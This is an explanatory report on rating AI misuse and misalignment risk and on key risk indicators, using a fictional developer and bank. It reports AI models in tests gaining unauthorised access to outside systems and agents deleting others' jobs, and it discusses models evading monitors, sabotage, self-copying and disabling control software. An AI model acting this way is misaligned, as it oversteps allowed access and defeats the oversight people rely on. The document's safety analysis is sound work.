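Critics of quantitative limits can argue that risk estimates are unreliable even in the nuclear industry, which has far better data. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that monitors nuclear safety, compared the Sequoyah and Watts Bar plants in Tennessee, which share a design and an owner. Analysts first calculated that an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar, but after recalculation the figure fell to twice as likely. If estimates for two nearly identical plants can change this much, a figure of 0.00004 for biological misuse looks far more exact than it is.

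The critics are right that Larkfield shouldn't treat 0.00004 as a precise measurement, but rejecting the calculation doesn't remove the uncertainty. A company that releases the model without a number has still decided that the risk is acceptable, and outsiders can't see which assumption to challenge. Murray and colleagues published their figures partly so that experts could find where they disagree. In 1987, the NRC's advisers similarly accepted that nobody could calculate the risks precisely, but thought staff would be "better able to make balanced and consistent decisions" with the goals than without them.

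Some decisions also don't need a precise estimate. With safeguards that fail one time in five, Larkfield's estimated risk was 20 times its share. Even if the analysts had overestimated the chance of a successful attack by a factor of ten, the risk would still be twice the share, and Larkfield should not release the model. If safeguards failed 0.9% of the time, the estimate would be just inside the limit, and even a small error could reverse the decision. The safety margin in the EU Code is meant for cases like this. Larkfield could, for example, require the estimate to stay within its share even with the most pessimistic plausible value for each uncertain input.

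Relying on expert guesses is also a problem when the guesser wants a particular answer. A manager who needs a lower risk estimate can change 0.002 to 0.0005 and defend it as a matter of judgement. That would raise the acceptable failure rate from 1% to 4%, and nobody could prove the new estimate wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors and giving each only one step to estimate. An assessor who sees only the laboratory step doesn't know what figure would allow the release. Larkfield could also have the assessors finish before it tests the safeguards, so that nobody can choose the inputs to fit the test results.

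### Should the limit depend on what rivals do?

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with a comparable dangerous capability but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

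There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. If a rival published an equally capable model that anyone could download and run without safeguards, attackers would use that one, and Larkfield's strict checks would mainly inconvenience honest biologists. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written that one developer's precautions achieve much less if others don't match them.

But the argument is much weaker when the rival has some safeguards. Suppose the rival's safeguards fail 20% of the time, and attackers try both models. Larkfield adds to the risk only when its own safeguards fail and the rival's hold. If the two sets fail independently, Larkfield's failure rate could rise from 1% to only 1.25% before the added risk exceeded its share. At a failure rate of 10%, Larkfield would still be twice as protective as the rival, but it would add 0.00032 a year to the risk, eight times its share.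 Being safer than a careless competitor is therefore a poor test. If the same tricks often defeated both companies' safeguards, so that failures were not independent, Larkfield would add less than this.

The clause can also let risk build up. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies count their competitors' expected models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Risk can also compound if the baseline includes a company's own earlier models. If each release could add 10% to the risk left by the one before, ten releases would multiply the risk by about 2.6, even though each increase looked small. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers use different baselines. OpenAI avoids a rising baseline in its lower biological threshold by comparing the model's help with the tools available in 2021.

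Larkfield could allow for rivals without giving up its limit. It could raise the acceptable failure rate only as far as the calculation allows, publish the calculation, and restore the old limit once the rival improved its safeguards or withdrew its model. A common minimum standard for all developers would reduce the need for such a clause, and Anterola and colleagues argue for one for this reason. They note that enforcing it would require a body that could audit companies' safeguards and penalise companies that fall short, and that no existing law provides such a body for a shared standard.

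## How should remaining risk be rated when nobody knows how well the safeguards work?

Larkfield can stay within its limit for biological misuse only if its safeguards fail no more than 1% of the time. That figure comes from the usual formula for residual risk:

residual risk = inherent risk × share of attempts that the controls miss

Larkfield faces two serious attempts a year, each with a 0.002 chance of success, so its inherent risk is 0.004 a year. Safeguards that stop 99% of attempts reduce this to 0.00004, which is exactly the limit.

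The formula is right only if the safeguards run wherever attackers use the model, real attackers are no better at beating them than the testers were, and the people who get through are no more dangerous than the people who don't. Suppose a tenth of attempts come from experts, who have a 0.011 chance of success, and the rest come from less skilled people, who have a 0.001 chance. The average chance is still 0.002. If the safeguards miss 5.5% of the experts and 0.5% of the others, the average miss rate is still 1%. But the residual risk is 0.00013 a year, more than three times the formula's answer.

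### Estimating the risk without safeguards

Inherent risk is hypothetical, so developers approximate it by testing models with the safeguards off. The AI commentator Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic looks at how useful its models are for typical biology tasks, how much they help people in trials, how they compare with experts, and what experts think of them.

These tests measure help with particular tasks, so analysts have to infer the effect on a whole attack. Anthropic cites a study of 2025 models that found an uplift of 1.42 times. If making a weapon took five steps, and the model made success at each step 1.42 times as likely, the chance of completing all five would rise almost sixfold (1.42⁵ ≈ 5.8). If the model helped with only one step, the chance would rise by 42%. The tests also can't measure how many people will try. That number may depend on the safeguards,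 because some people won't bother with a model they expect to refuse.

Testing without safeguards creates some risk. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes hacking tests in which its Claude models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In four incidents, they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

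### A safeguard that may not be running

Even a perfect test of Larkfield's safeguards would only show how well they work when they are on. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they aren't running on the traffic that attackers use. The risk is then 0.00004 with 90% probability and the full 0.004 with 10% probability:

0.9 × 0.00004 + 0.1 × 0.004 = 0.000436

The expected risk is about 0.00044 a year, eleven times the original estimate. More than 90% of it comes from the possibility that the safeguards are off.

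| Chance that the safeguards are off | Expected risk if they miss 1% when on | Expected risk if they miss 0.1% when on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00004 | 0.000004 |
| 1% | 0.00008 | 0.000044 |
| 10% | 0.00044 | 0.00040 |

In the bottom row, making the safeguards ten times better reduces the expected risk by only about 7%. Larkfield would reduce it much more by checking that the safeguards are on, because cutting the chance that they are off from 10% to 1% would alone reduce the risk by more than 80%.

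If Larkfield sent all 299 of its planned test attacks through the public chat window, the results would not show how well its safeguards work against contractors or business customers who reach the model another way. Leaving 10% of traffic uncovered could also mean much more than a 10% chance of missing an attacker, because an attacker who found the uncovered route could use it every time. The risk would then be close to the full 0.004.

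### When two layers fail together

Larkfield could get its 99% figure from two layers of protection, the model's training to refuse and the automatic screening of requests. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them.

But the failures may not be independent. Suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses share a cause, such as a topic that was missing from the training data for both. Then 1% of attacks get past both layers for that reason. Each layer misses another 9% for reasons of its own, so another 0.81% (0.09 × 0.09) get past both. In total, about 1.8% get through, and the residual risk is 0.00007 a year, well over the limit.

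A third layer with the same weakness would only reduce the share that gets through to about 1.07%, because that weakness would still let 1% past all three. Three fully independent layers would let through 0.1%. Larkfield would gain more from a layer that works differently, such as identity checks, than from another filter trained on the same examples.

An operational mistake can also be a common cause of failure. For example, someone might change a single setting that turns off both the screening and the log that reviewers use to find suspicious accounts.

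### Eleven months without biological filters

Anthropic made a mistake of this kind. In May 2025 it first deployed models with classifiers, automatic filters that are meant to stop the models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed that until April 2026 the classifiers had not run on any traffic from the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers.

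*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations. A setting intended only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could have found a dangerous request later without going back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

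Anthropic had tested the classifiers before it used them. In its May 2025 report on the safeguards, it described attacks by human testers, automated evaluations and rewards for outsiders who found weaknesses, and warned that the safeguards' effectiveness "may shift dynamically". Tests like these show whether a classifier recognises a dangerous request, but can't reveal that a large group of people is sending requests the classifier never sees.

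After discovering the gap, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people sent during the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to get harmful answers, leaving 62 from other sources. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no misuse and had fixed the gap.

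This is fairly reassuring, though searches of old transcripts can miss things. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases of its models breaking into real systems and found three. In August, staff gathering transcripts for outside evaluators found a fourth in a set that the search had missed. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. The biological review covered every message, but it relied on one model to recognise a dangerous conversation.

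In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from known types of biological and chemical weapons as "very low". In August it revised the February rating to "low" because it had learned that one of its main controls was off for some users at the time, not because the threat had changed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security content of Anthropic's report, calls the revision a "quiet retroactive downgrade". Correcting an old rating is good practice, because anyone comparing February with August would otherwise think the risk had risen.

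Anthropic was more worried that it might have similar gaps it hadn't found. Mowshowitz shares this worry, and the company's own report gives reasons for it. Staff had misconfigured the filters that should have kept certain transcripts out of the training data, and nobody noticed for several generations of models. In another case, an employee's AI agents worked without monitoring on computers with very sensitive resources, and were discovered only because they deleted other jobs there, apparently by accident. Given this record, Larkfield's 10% chance that a safeguard is off doesn't look especially pessimistic.

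### Anthropic's case for a "low" misalignment rating

In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low". Misalignment is harder to rate than misuse because nobody knows whether a dangerous form of it exists in the model. Anthropic still used a version of the residual-risk formula, multiplying together the probability that a kind of misalignment exists, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm the company would fail to prevent.

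It applied this to three kinds of misalignment, with verbal judgements in place of numbers.

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood or expected harm | Would Anthropic prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown and present across many situations | Very unlikely to exist in a severe form | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and present only in particular situations | Low expected harm | Likely |

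Anthropic considered eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, or copying itself to outside computers. It argued that these eight were enough to consider, and that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned was low.

Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine Anthropic's oversight. In tests, the models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions. If they can't hide misbehaviour, then Anthropic's failure to find severe misalignment is good evidence that there is little of it. Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is false, many of the others fail as well. The eight claims therefore provide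 less reassurance than eight independent arguments would.

The evidence for this claim is open to some doubt. In about 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and 2.7% for the later Mythos 5, the process that scored the model could see its written reasoning. This can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well, whether or not it reflects what the model is doing. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believes the exposure made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring.

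Anthropic also argues that a model would probably have to misbehave many times to cause a catastrophe, and that staff would catch it at least once. If monitoring has a 10% chance of catching each attempt, the chance of catching at least one of 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But if the model always acts where there is no monitoring, the chance is zero however many attempts it makes.

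Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The higher rating seems right. The incidents caused no catastrophe, but Anthropic had not noticed for months that models in its tests could reach the internet, and its argument depends on noticing when something goes wrong.

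Mowshowitz argues that the total risk can't be "very low" if the risk from deliberate misalignment, which is part of that total, is "low". Mowshowitz also doubts that ruling out eight imagined pathways is much evidence about the ones nobody imagined, and is inclined to call the risk "medium".

### What METR's review could establish

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and developers' safety claims, reviewed the misalignment argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the reviewers questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

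Their agreement is useful evidence about Anthropic's reasoning, because reviewers who disagree with a company's method have little reason to accept its conclusion out of politeness. It is much weaker evidence about the controls, because a reviewer who finds a weak step in a written argument still can't tell from the document whether a monitor is running on every employee's account. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's biological classifiers were off for 50,000 people, and nobody could have discovered this by reading a description of the classifiers.

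METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6, similarly found several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak but agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It reached that conclusion partly because people had already used the model for weeks without serious trouble.

A quiet period like that can rule out only frequent problems. If serious incidents happened at random about once every three weeks, the chance of seeing none in ten weeks would be roughly 5%. Ten quiet weeks are good evidence against a higher rate than that, but almost no evidence about an event that might happen once in a thousand years. They can still help estimate the risk of a catastrophe if many smaller, noticeable incidents would come before it.

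### Separate ratings for design and operation

Auditors ask whether a control would work if people used it as intended, and whether people are using it that way. Larkfield could record both answers in its register and not lower a risk's rating because of a control until it has evidence on each.

| Control | Does the design work? | Is it running? | Credit in the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Stops 90% of test attacks | Yes, because it is part of the model | Misses 10% |
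| Automatic screening | Stops 90% of test attacks | Confirmed for the public and business customers, but not for contractors | Misses 10% for confirmed groups; no credit for contractors |
| Identity checks | Not yet tested | Yes, for every applicant | None |
| Suspending suspicious accounts | Not yet tested | Unknown, because the logs are incomplete | None |

For the public and business customers, the two credited layers together let through 1.8% of attacks, so the residual risk is 0.00007 a year if every attacker belongs to one of those groups. If every attacker is a contractor, only the model's training counts and the risk is 0.0004 a year. Larkfield doesn't know which group attackers will come from, so it should record the whole range from 0.00007 to 0.0004. If the inherent risk could also be three times too high or too low, the range widens to between about 0.00002 and 0.0012. Only the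 bottom of that range is within the limit of 0.00004, and the board would not have known this if Larkfield had reported a single figure of 0.00004.

Giving no credit to an untested control is almost certainly too harsh, since identity checks must deter some people. Larkfield should keep using the checks anyway. The no-credit rule requires a team that wants a lower rating to test its controls, and it stops managers from offsetting a known weakness with a safeguard that has been written down but mostly not put into practice.

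Larkfield can test whether its screening is operating with fairly little effort. Each day it could send harmless test requests that the screening should block from every type of account, and check that each request appears in the log. A fault like Anthropic's would then last about a day instead of eleven months.

Outsiders can also test how safeguards work in operation, if the company gives them access. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of a model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also see the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempts almost immediately, so METR concluded that current models would find this very hard. A company could reasonably use that result to give the monitoring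 credit against models that have to plan in writing, and much less credit against models that don't. METR also had extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Words or numbers

The best argument for verbal ratings is that numbers can make a guess look like a measurement. Nobody has data on how often severe misalignment occurs, so a figure such as 0.03% would mostly reflect the intuition of whoever chose it. Experts may also agree that a risk is low without agreeing on a figure. Anthropic writes that its staff have no consensus on a specific likelihood for the harms that could follow from automating AI research. Verbal ratings also let a company raise a rating because it has become less certain,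 as Anthropic did for misalignment, without implying that it calculated the size of the change.

But Mowshowitz doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions and calls the result "kind of vibey". METR agreed with a rating of "very low" early in 2026 and "low" in October, for different models, and a reader can't tell whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. A board also can't compare "low" with a limit of 1 in 25,000, or add a "low" risk from misalignment to a "low" risk from weapons.

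Anthropic has been more specific about new kinds of biological weapon. According to Mowshowitz, it put the chance that a given well-resourced group attempts to develop one at 1–10%, the chance of success at 1–10%, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon at 5–20% per decade. It treated an overall chance of 1 in 50 per decade as a high estimate and mentioned others as low as 1 in 20,000. Ten such groups would produce those two figures (10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00005). The high estimate is 400 times the low one, so the numbers are far from precise. Mowshowitz can still say which ones look wrong, and considers the chance of use, for example, much too low.

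A numerical scale can also be too coarse. Residual risks of 0.00004 and 0.00044 both fall in Larkfield's lowest likelihood band, so the rating in the register wouldn't change if the company learned that its screening might be off.

Larkfield could keep the words and attach a narrower range to each. It might use "low" for a chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year, and "very low" for anything smaller. A 10% chance that the safeguards were off would then move its biological risk from "very low" to "low", the same correction Anthropic made to its February assessment.

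## What makes a key risk indicator useful?

Larkfield would move its biological risk from "very low" to "low" only if somebody realised that the screening might be off. Between reviews of the register, staff depend on key risk indicators to notice such changes. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, describes metrics of this kind as a source of early warning in *Operational risk* (2026). It adds that effective ones are clearly linked to particular risks and controls. Much of the practical advice comes from people who manage operational risks such as fraud and system failures.

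### Exposure, cause, control and loss

Calder Bank, the fictional lender, sends payments for business customers. When a customer's file fails the automatic checks, staff type in the payment details by hand, and sometimes the money goes to the wrong account. A second employee has to compare each hand-typed payment with the customer's instructions before releasing it. The bank could measure the risk of a misdirected payment at four points.

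| Type of indicator | What it measures | Calder's version | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | How much could go wrong | Value of payments sent each day | Before an error |
| Cause | A condition that makes errors more likely | Hand-typed payments per checker | Before an error |
| Control failure | A control that isn't working as intended | Share of hand-typed payments released without a second check | Usually before a loss |
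| Loss | Harm that has already happened | Payments sent to the wrong account | After an error |

Whether an indicator measures a risk or a control can depend on who uses it. The Institute of Operational Risk's *Key Risk Indicators* (2010), a guide from a professional body, gives the example of trades that the other party has not yet confirmed. For the team that confirms trades, the number of unconfirmed trades shows how well its control works. For the team that settles them, the same number measures a risk, because unconfirmed trades are more likely to fail. *Six steps for preventive KRIs* treats signs of control failure as early warnings because a failed control raises the risk of a loss.

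Leading indicators change before the harm, and lagging indicators change after it. *Developing Key Risk Indicators to Strengthen Enterprise Risk Management*, a paper for COSO (Beasley, Branson and Hancock, 2010), uses unpaid invoices as an example. The amount a company has written off is a lagging indicator, while the financial results of its 25 largest customers are a leading one because they may show which customers will struggle to pay next. The paper also describes a chain of buffet restaurants that tracks petrol prices, because families who spend more on fuel eat out less.

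An earlier signal gives managers more time, but it is usually less reliable. Petrol prices can rise without the restaurants losing customers, for example if wages rise too. The Institute of Operational Risk says truly leading indicators are rare, and warns that extending a past trend does not produce one. If Calder's errors rose from three to four to five, a forecast of six would assume that whatever caused the rise will continue.

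### From a register entry to an indicator

Beasley and colleagues recommend starting with a past event and working backwards to its causes. Suppose Calder investigates a $400,000 payment that went to the wrong company and finds that a large customer had changed its accounting software that week and its files had failed the automatic checks. Staff typed 1,600 payments by hand in one day instead of the usual 900 or so, and the eight people checking them had to rush.

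The bank could take an indicator from each step. It could ask customers about planned software changes, which would give it weeks of warning, but many of those changes would cause no trouble. It could count misdirected payments, which would be accurate but would come too late to prevent them. The number of hand-typed payments per checker is a reasonable compromise, because a manager can see it rising by noon and bring in more checkers the same day.

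Staff then have to define the number, including whether a payment counts as hand-typed if someone corrected a single digit, and how to count a checker who worked half a day. They should take the figures from the payment system's log instead of the team's tally, because Beasley and colleagues point out that the people who manage a risk are the least objective source of data about it.

The Institute of Operational Risk advises collecting at least six months of data, and preferably a year's, before setting thresholds. Calder's year might look like this:

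| Hand-typed payments per checker | Days | Payments typed by hand | Errors | Errors per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 110 a day | 225 | 200,000 | 30 | 1.5 |
| About 200 a day | 25 | 40,000 | 18 | 4.5 |

If workload made no difference, the busy days would have had about eight errors instead of 18. The bank therefore sets a threshold of 150 payments per checker. Above that, the payments manager has to borrow trained checkers from another team. Above 200, the manager also has to hold non-urgent payments until the next day.

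But 30 of the 48 errors happened on ordinary days, when this indicator would have given no warning. An indicator of one cause will miss errors with other causes, so Calder also counts the errors themselves.

### Green, amber and red

Many firms divide an indicator's range into green, amber and red. Green needs no action, amber needs a closer look, and red usually brings in someone more senior. In an example from the Institute of Operational Risk, a firm normally has 50 to 100 open complaints a month. At 100 the local managers have to act, at 120 their division also hears about it, and at 150 general management does too. The gaps between these thresholds give local managers time to fix the problem before it reaches their superiors.

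Some indicators also need a lower threshold. If the automatic checks normally reject a few payment files a day and suddenly reject none, they may have stopped running.

Calder's misdirected payments average four a month, and the bank sets amber at eight and red at ten. If errors occur independently and at a steady rate, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of *m*, the chance of exactly *k* errors in a month is:

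e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ ÷ k!

With an average of four errors a month, these chances add up to about 5% for eight or more errors and about 0.8% for ten or more. Calder would therefore see amber or worse by chance about once every 20 months, and red about once every ten years.

If a software fault doubles the true rate to eight errors a month, red still appears in only about 28% of months. There is a 37% chance that three months pass without a red reading and a 14% chance that six do. Managers who wait for red before looking for a fault could miss this one for half a year.

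The table compares some other rules over a three-month quarter.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm at the normal rate | Chance of an alarm if the rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Any month with 10 or more errors | 2.4% | 63% |
| Any month with 8 or more | 15% | 91% |
| Two months in a row with 8 or more | 0.5% | 43% |
| Quarterly total of 20 or more | 2.1% | 82% |

Lowering the monthly threshold from ten to eight catches most doublings, but produces about six times as many false alarms. The quarterly total catches more doublings than the monthly limit of ten and produces fewer false alarms, because random highs and lows partly cancel out over three months. However, managers have to wait for the quarter to end. If the rate doubled only in the last month, the expected total would be 16, and the chance of an alarm would be 19%. Calder could use both the monthly and quarterly rules, which would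 produce a few more false alarms than either alone.

Managers can also watch for trends. The Institute of Operational Risk suggests that complaints rising from 50 to 60, 70 and 80 may justify an alert before they reach the limit of 100. This works less well for small counts. At Calder's normal rate, errors would rise for four months in a row about 1.5% of the time by chance. Once the rate had settled at eight, the chance of four straight rises would still be only about 2%, so a trend rule can help while a risk is climbing but not after it has jumped to a new level.

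The right response to an alarm depends on how often the risk changes. If the true rate is double its normal level in one month out of 20, about 65% of red readings would reflect a real change, but only 36% of readings at amber or worse would. Amber should therefore lead to something that takes little effort, such as reading the month's error reports, and red can justify more effort. The Institute of Operational Risk warns that people eventually ignore alerts if too many are false.

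These figures also assume that one error doesn't lead to another. If each faulty file misdirected two payments, an average of four errors a month would mean two faulty files. Normal months would then reach amber 14% of the time and red 5%. Calder could avoid this by counting faulty files instead of payments.

### Do indicators predict losses?

The most direct test is in Kim and Won's *Supervising Operational Risks* (2011). They collected monthly data on 30 indicators from six large Korean banks between January 2007 and June 2010. One indicator counted large withdrawals in which staff had let regular customers skip the usual identity checks, a practice that a dishonest employee could exploit. They rated each reading from 1 to 5, averaged the ratings into a single index for the six banks, and compared the index with the number of operational losses above 10 million won (roughly $9,000).

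The index had little relationship with losses in the same month, but it explained 35% of the variation in the number of losses six months later. This is encouraging, because six months is long enough to fix many problems. But the researchers chose the six-month gap because it gave the strongest correlation, and tested it on the same 42 months of data. The published figures also don't quite match, because the six-month correlation was 0.53, which would normally mean that the index explained about 28% of the variation, not 35%.

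Both series also seemed to drift over time instead of returning to a stable level, and two drifting series can look related when they aren't. Kim and Won got a similar result from a model designed for such data, though they acknowledged that their sample was limited. They also predicted the number of losses across all six banks, not how large the losses would be or which bank would suffer them. A few very large events often account for most of a bank's operational losses, so the number of losses may be a poor guide to the total amount lost.

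Little other research addresses the question. In *Modernising operational risk management in financial institutions via data-driven causal factors analysis*, Cornwell, Bilson and colleagues (2023) reviewed research on data analytics and operational risk in finance and found that only 13% of it was about predicting risk. Few of the data-driven studies of causes combined records of daily operations with records of losses, and testing indicators requires both. In a later study, Cornwell and colleagues used a Bayesian network to combine the two at an Australian insurance company and judged the approach effective, but the study covered only that firm.

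Banks have also found indicators hard to put into practice. In 2014 the Basel Committee published self-assessments by 60 systemically important banks in 20 jurisdictions. Risk and performance indicators got the lowest ratings of any operational risk tool, and more than half of the banks had not fully introduced them in every business line. Nobody checked the answers on site, so actual practice may have been worse.

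The evidence that indicators predict losses is therefore limited, and a company should test its own. Beasley and colleagues recommend continually checking how well each indicator predicts events, and warn that a poorly designed one can create "a false sense of security". Calder could record what staff found after every alarm and what the indicators had shown before every serious error. After two years, it would know which indicators had given useful warnings and which had mostly wasted people's time.

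### Too many indicators

When choosing indicators, companies often begin with the data they already have. Calder's systems already record how many employees have finished their payments training, so that number is easy to report, but it doesn't show whether checkers are rushing. *Causal analysis of operational risk for deriving effective key risk indicators* (Andersen, Häger and Vormeland, 2016) observes that firms often make up for weak indicators by adding more.

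In a 2010 survey that Kim and Won cite, 18 banks in Korea averaged 193 indicators each. If each indicator had the same false alarm rates as Calder's error count, a bank would see about ten false ambers and one or two false reds every month. A real warning would be easy to overlook among them. The Basel Committee says both too much data and too little get in the way of decisions.

Beasley and colleagues suggest starting with the five to ten most significant risks and asking each risk's owner for one or two indicators. A company can combine many indicators into an index, as Kim and Won did, but averaging them can hide a serious problem. If one of 30 indicators went from the best rating to the worst, the index would rise by only 0.13 on a five-point scale.

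### Moving the threshold and managing the number

Thresholds sometimes need to change. If Calder's payments grew by half and its staff were as careful as before, the bank would expect six errors a month, and 26% of months would be amber or worse. It could avoid this by measuring errors per 10,000 payments instead of total errors.

Raising a threshold just after a breach is harder to justify. Suppose the true error rate has doubled for a year, and managers reset the thresholds using that year's data. To keep false ambers at around 5%, they would move amber from eight to about 13, and the doubled rate would count as normal. The Institute of Operational Risk recommends a clear procedure for deciding who can propose and approve a change. Calder could also require a reason that doesn't depend on the latest readings, such as higher payment volumes, and show the old threshold in its reports for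 another year. Keeping a threshold unchanged does little if managers tolerate the breach, as some Australian financial companies did.

Staff can also improve an indicator's reading without reducing the risk. The Institute of Operational Risk cites Goodhart's law, under which a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. If managers' bonuses depended on the error count, a team might record three misdirected payments as one incident, or delay recording an error until the next month. The count would then fall even though customers lost as much money as before.

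The institute suggests an extra alert when more than four readings in a year come within 10% of a threshold, because some managers let a problem grow and act only when it is about to cause a breach. With a red threshold of ten errors a month, this means repeated counts of nine. If the true rate had doubled to eight, months with nine errors would be only slightly more common than months with ten (12% against 10%), so several nines and no tens would be a good reason to check the records.

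Calder could make gaming harder by comparing the error count with something the payments team doesn't control, such as customer complaints about missing money. Auditors could also take a random sample of payments each month and look for errors that nobody reported.

### When the count is zero

A loss count is least useful for rare events because a lack of incidents is only weak evidence that the risk is low, as with the first quiet weeks of Claude Opus 4.6. If Calder expects a fraud of more than $100 million about once every 20 years, the chance of five years without one is 78%, and it would still be 61% if the risk doubled.

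An indicator that counted these frauds would show green nearly every month and turn red only after the money was gone. Calder would do better to measure causes and control failures, such as how many employees can move $100 million without a second approval and how often someone overrides a payment limit. It could also send fake payment requests and record how many its controls stop. Larkfield needs the same kind of indicator for biological misuse, because it can't wait for attacks to happen before it measures the risk.

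Near misses, such as a fraud that a clerk stopped at the last moment, happen more often, so they provide more data. But a fall in reported near misses could mean either that fewer people are attempting fraud or that staff are noticing or reporting a smaller share of attempts. The staged requests would help Calder tell which, because it knows how many it sent and can check how many of them staff reported.

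## Which indicators could a frontier AI developer track, and what should each one trigger?

Larkfield can borrow some indicators from other developers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, ties safeguards to what its models can do and how much they speed up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of that research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives the company's dated safety goals.

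The table lists eight candidate indicators. "Practice" marks those that at least one developer already measures or publishes, "proposal" marks ideas from researchers, and "suggestion" marks indicators invented for Larkfield. The thresholds and actions are also invented, except for the doubling of research speed, which is Anthropic's threshold.

| Indicator | Source | Possible threshold | Action | Main weakness |
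|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability score | Practice at most frontier developers | Model would give an attacker more than a 0.00002 chance of success | Release only with safeguards that meet the failure limit | Models can max out the tests or recognise them |
| Speed-up of AI research | Practice at Anthropic and OpenAI | Twice the pace before AI contributed much | Tighten security and call in outside reviewers | Appears late, and its cause is hard to establish |
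| Misaligned actions in internal use | Practice at Anthropic, which monitors for them | One confirmed attempt to get around a control | Suspend that type of agent and search past logs | Leaves out whatever the monitors miss |
| Safeguard bypass rate | Proposal by Campos and colleagues | More than 1% of expert attack campaigns succeed | Restrict biology features until a fix passes testing | Real attackers may be better than the testers |
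| Share of traffic that monitoring covers | Suggestion | Under 99.9% on any route into the model | Close that route | Covered traffic may pass through a poor filter |
| Time to contain an incident | Suggestion | Over an hour from detection to shutdown in a drill | Let duty staff shut systems down without permission | Leaves out incidents that nobody detected |
| Overdue safety actions | Suggestion, based on Anthropic's dated goals | An action on a top-impact risk is 30 days late | Delay the next release until it is done | Managers can move the deadline |
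| Rivals' open-weight models | Practice: OpenAI and Anthropic both allow for rivals | A model anyone can download reaches Larkfield's capability threshold | Recalculate the risk and warn the government | Can become an excuse for weaker safeguards |

The coverage indicator could have helped Anthropic when its biological filters missed all contractor traffic for eleven months, as Constantin reported. The indicator needs a separate threshold for each route into the model. If contractors sent 0.1% of Larkfield's traffic, overall coverage could be 99.9% even if the filters screened none of the contractors' traffic. Larkfield should also take its traffic total from server or billing records. Traffic that skips screening may also be missing from the screening log, so coverage calculated from that log's total would always look complete.

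Expert attack campaigns are too expensive to run every week, but a developer can use automated attacks to estimate the bypass rate between campaigns. Anthropic aimed to find at least as many serious bypasses of its chemical and biological filters as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays people who report weaknesses. It reported completing this goal on 6 October 2026 with an automated system. Larkfield could run such a system after every model update and bring the experts back early if more attacks succeed. A low success rate for automated attacks would not prove that experts would also fail.

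The last indicator is useful mainly as a warning. If open-weight models usually reached Larkfield's scores six months later, the company could tell governments roughly when an ability it controls would become available without safeguards.

### Capability thresholds are indicators with actions attached

A capability threshold works like Calder's limit of 150 hand-typed payments per checker. The developer tracks a test score and strengthens its safeguards when the score crosses the threshold. The main difference is that Calder can borrow more checkers the same day, while a safeguard may take months to build.

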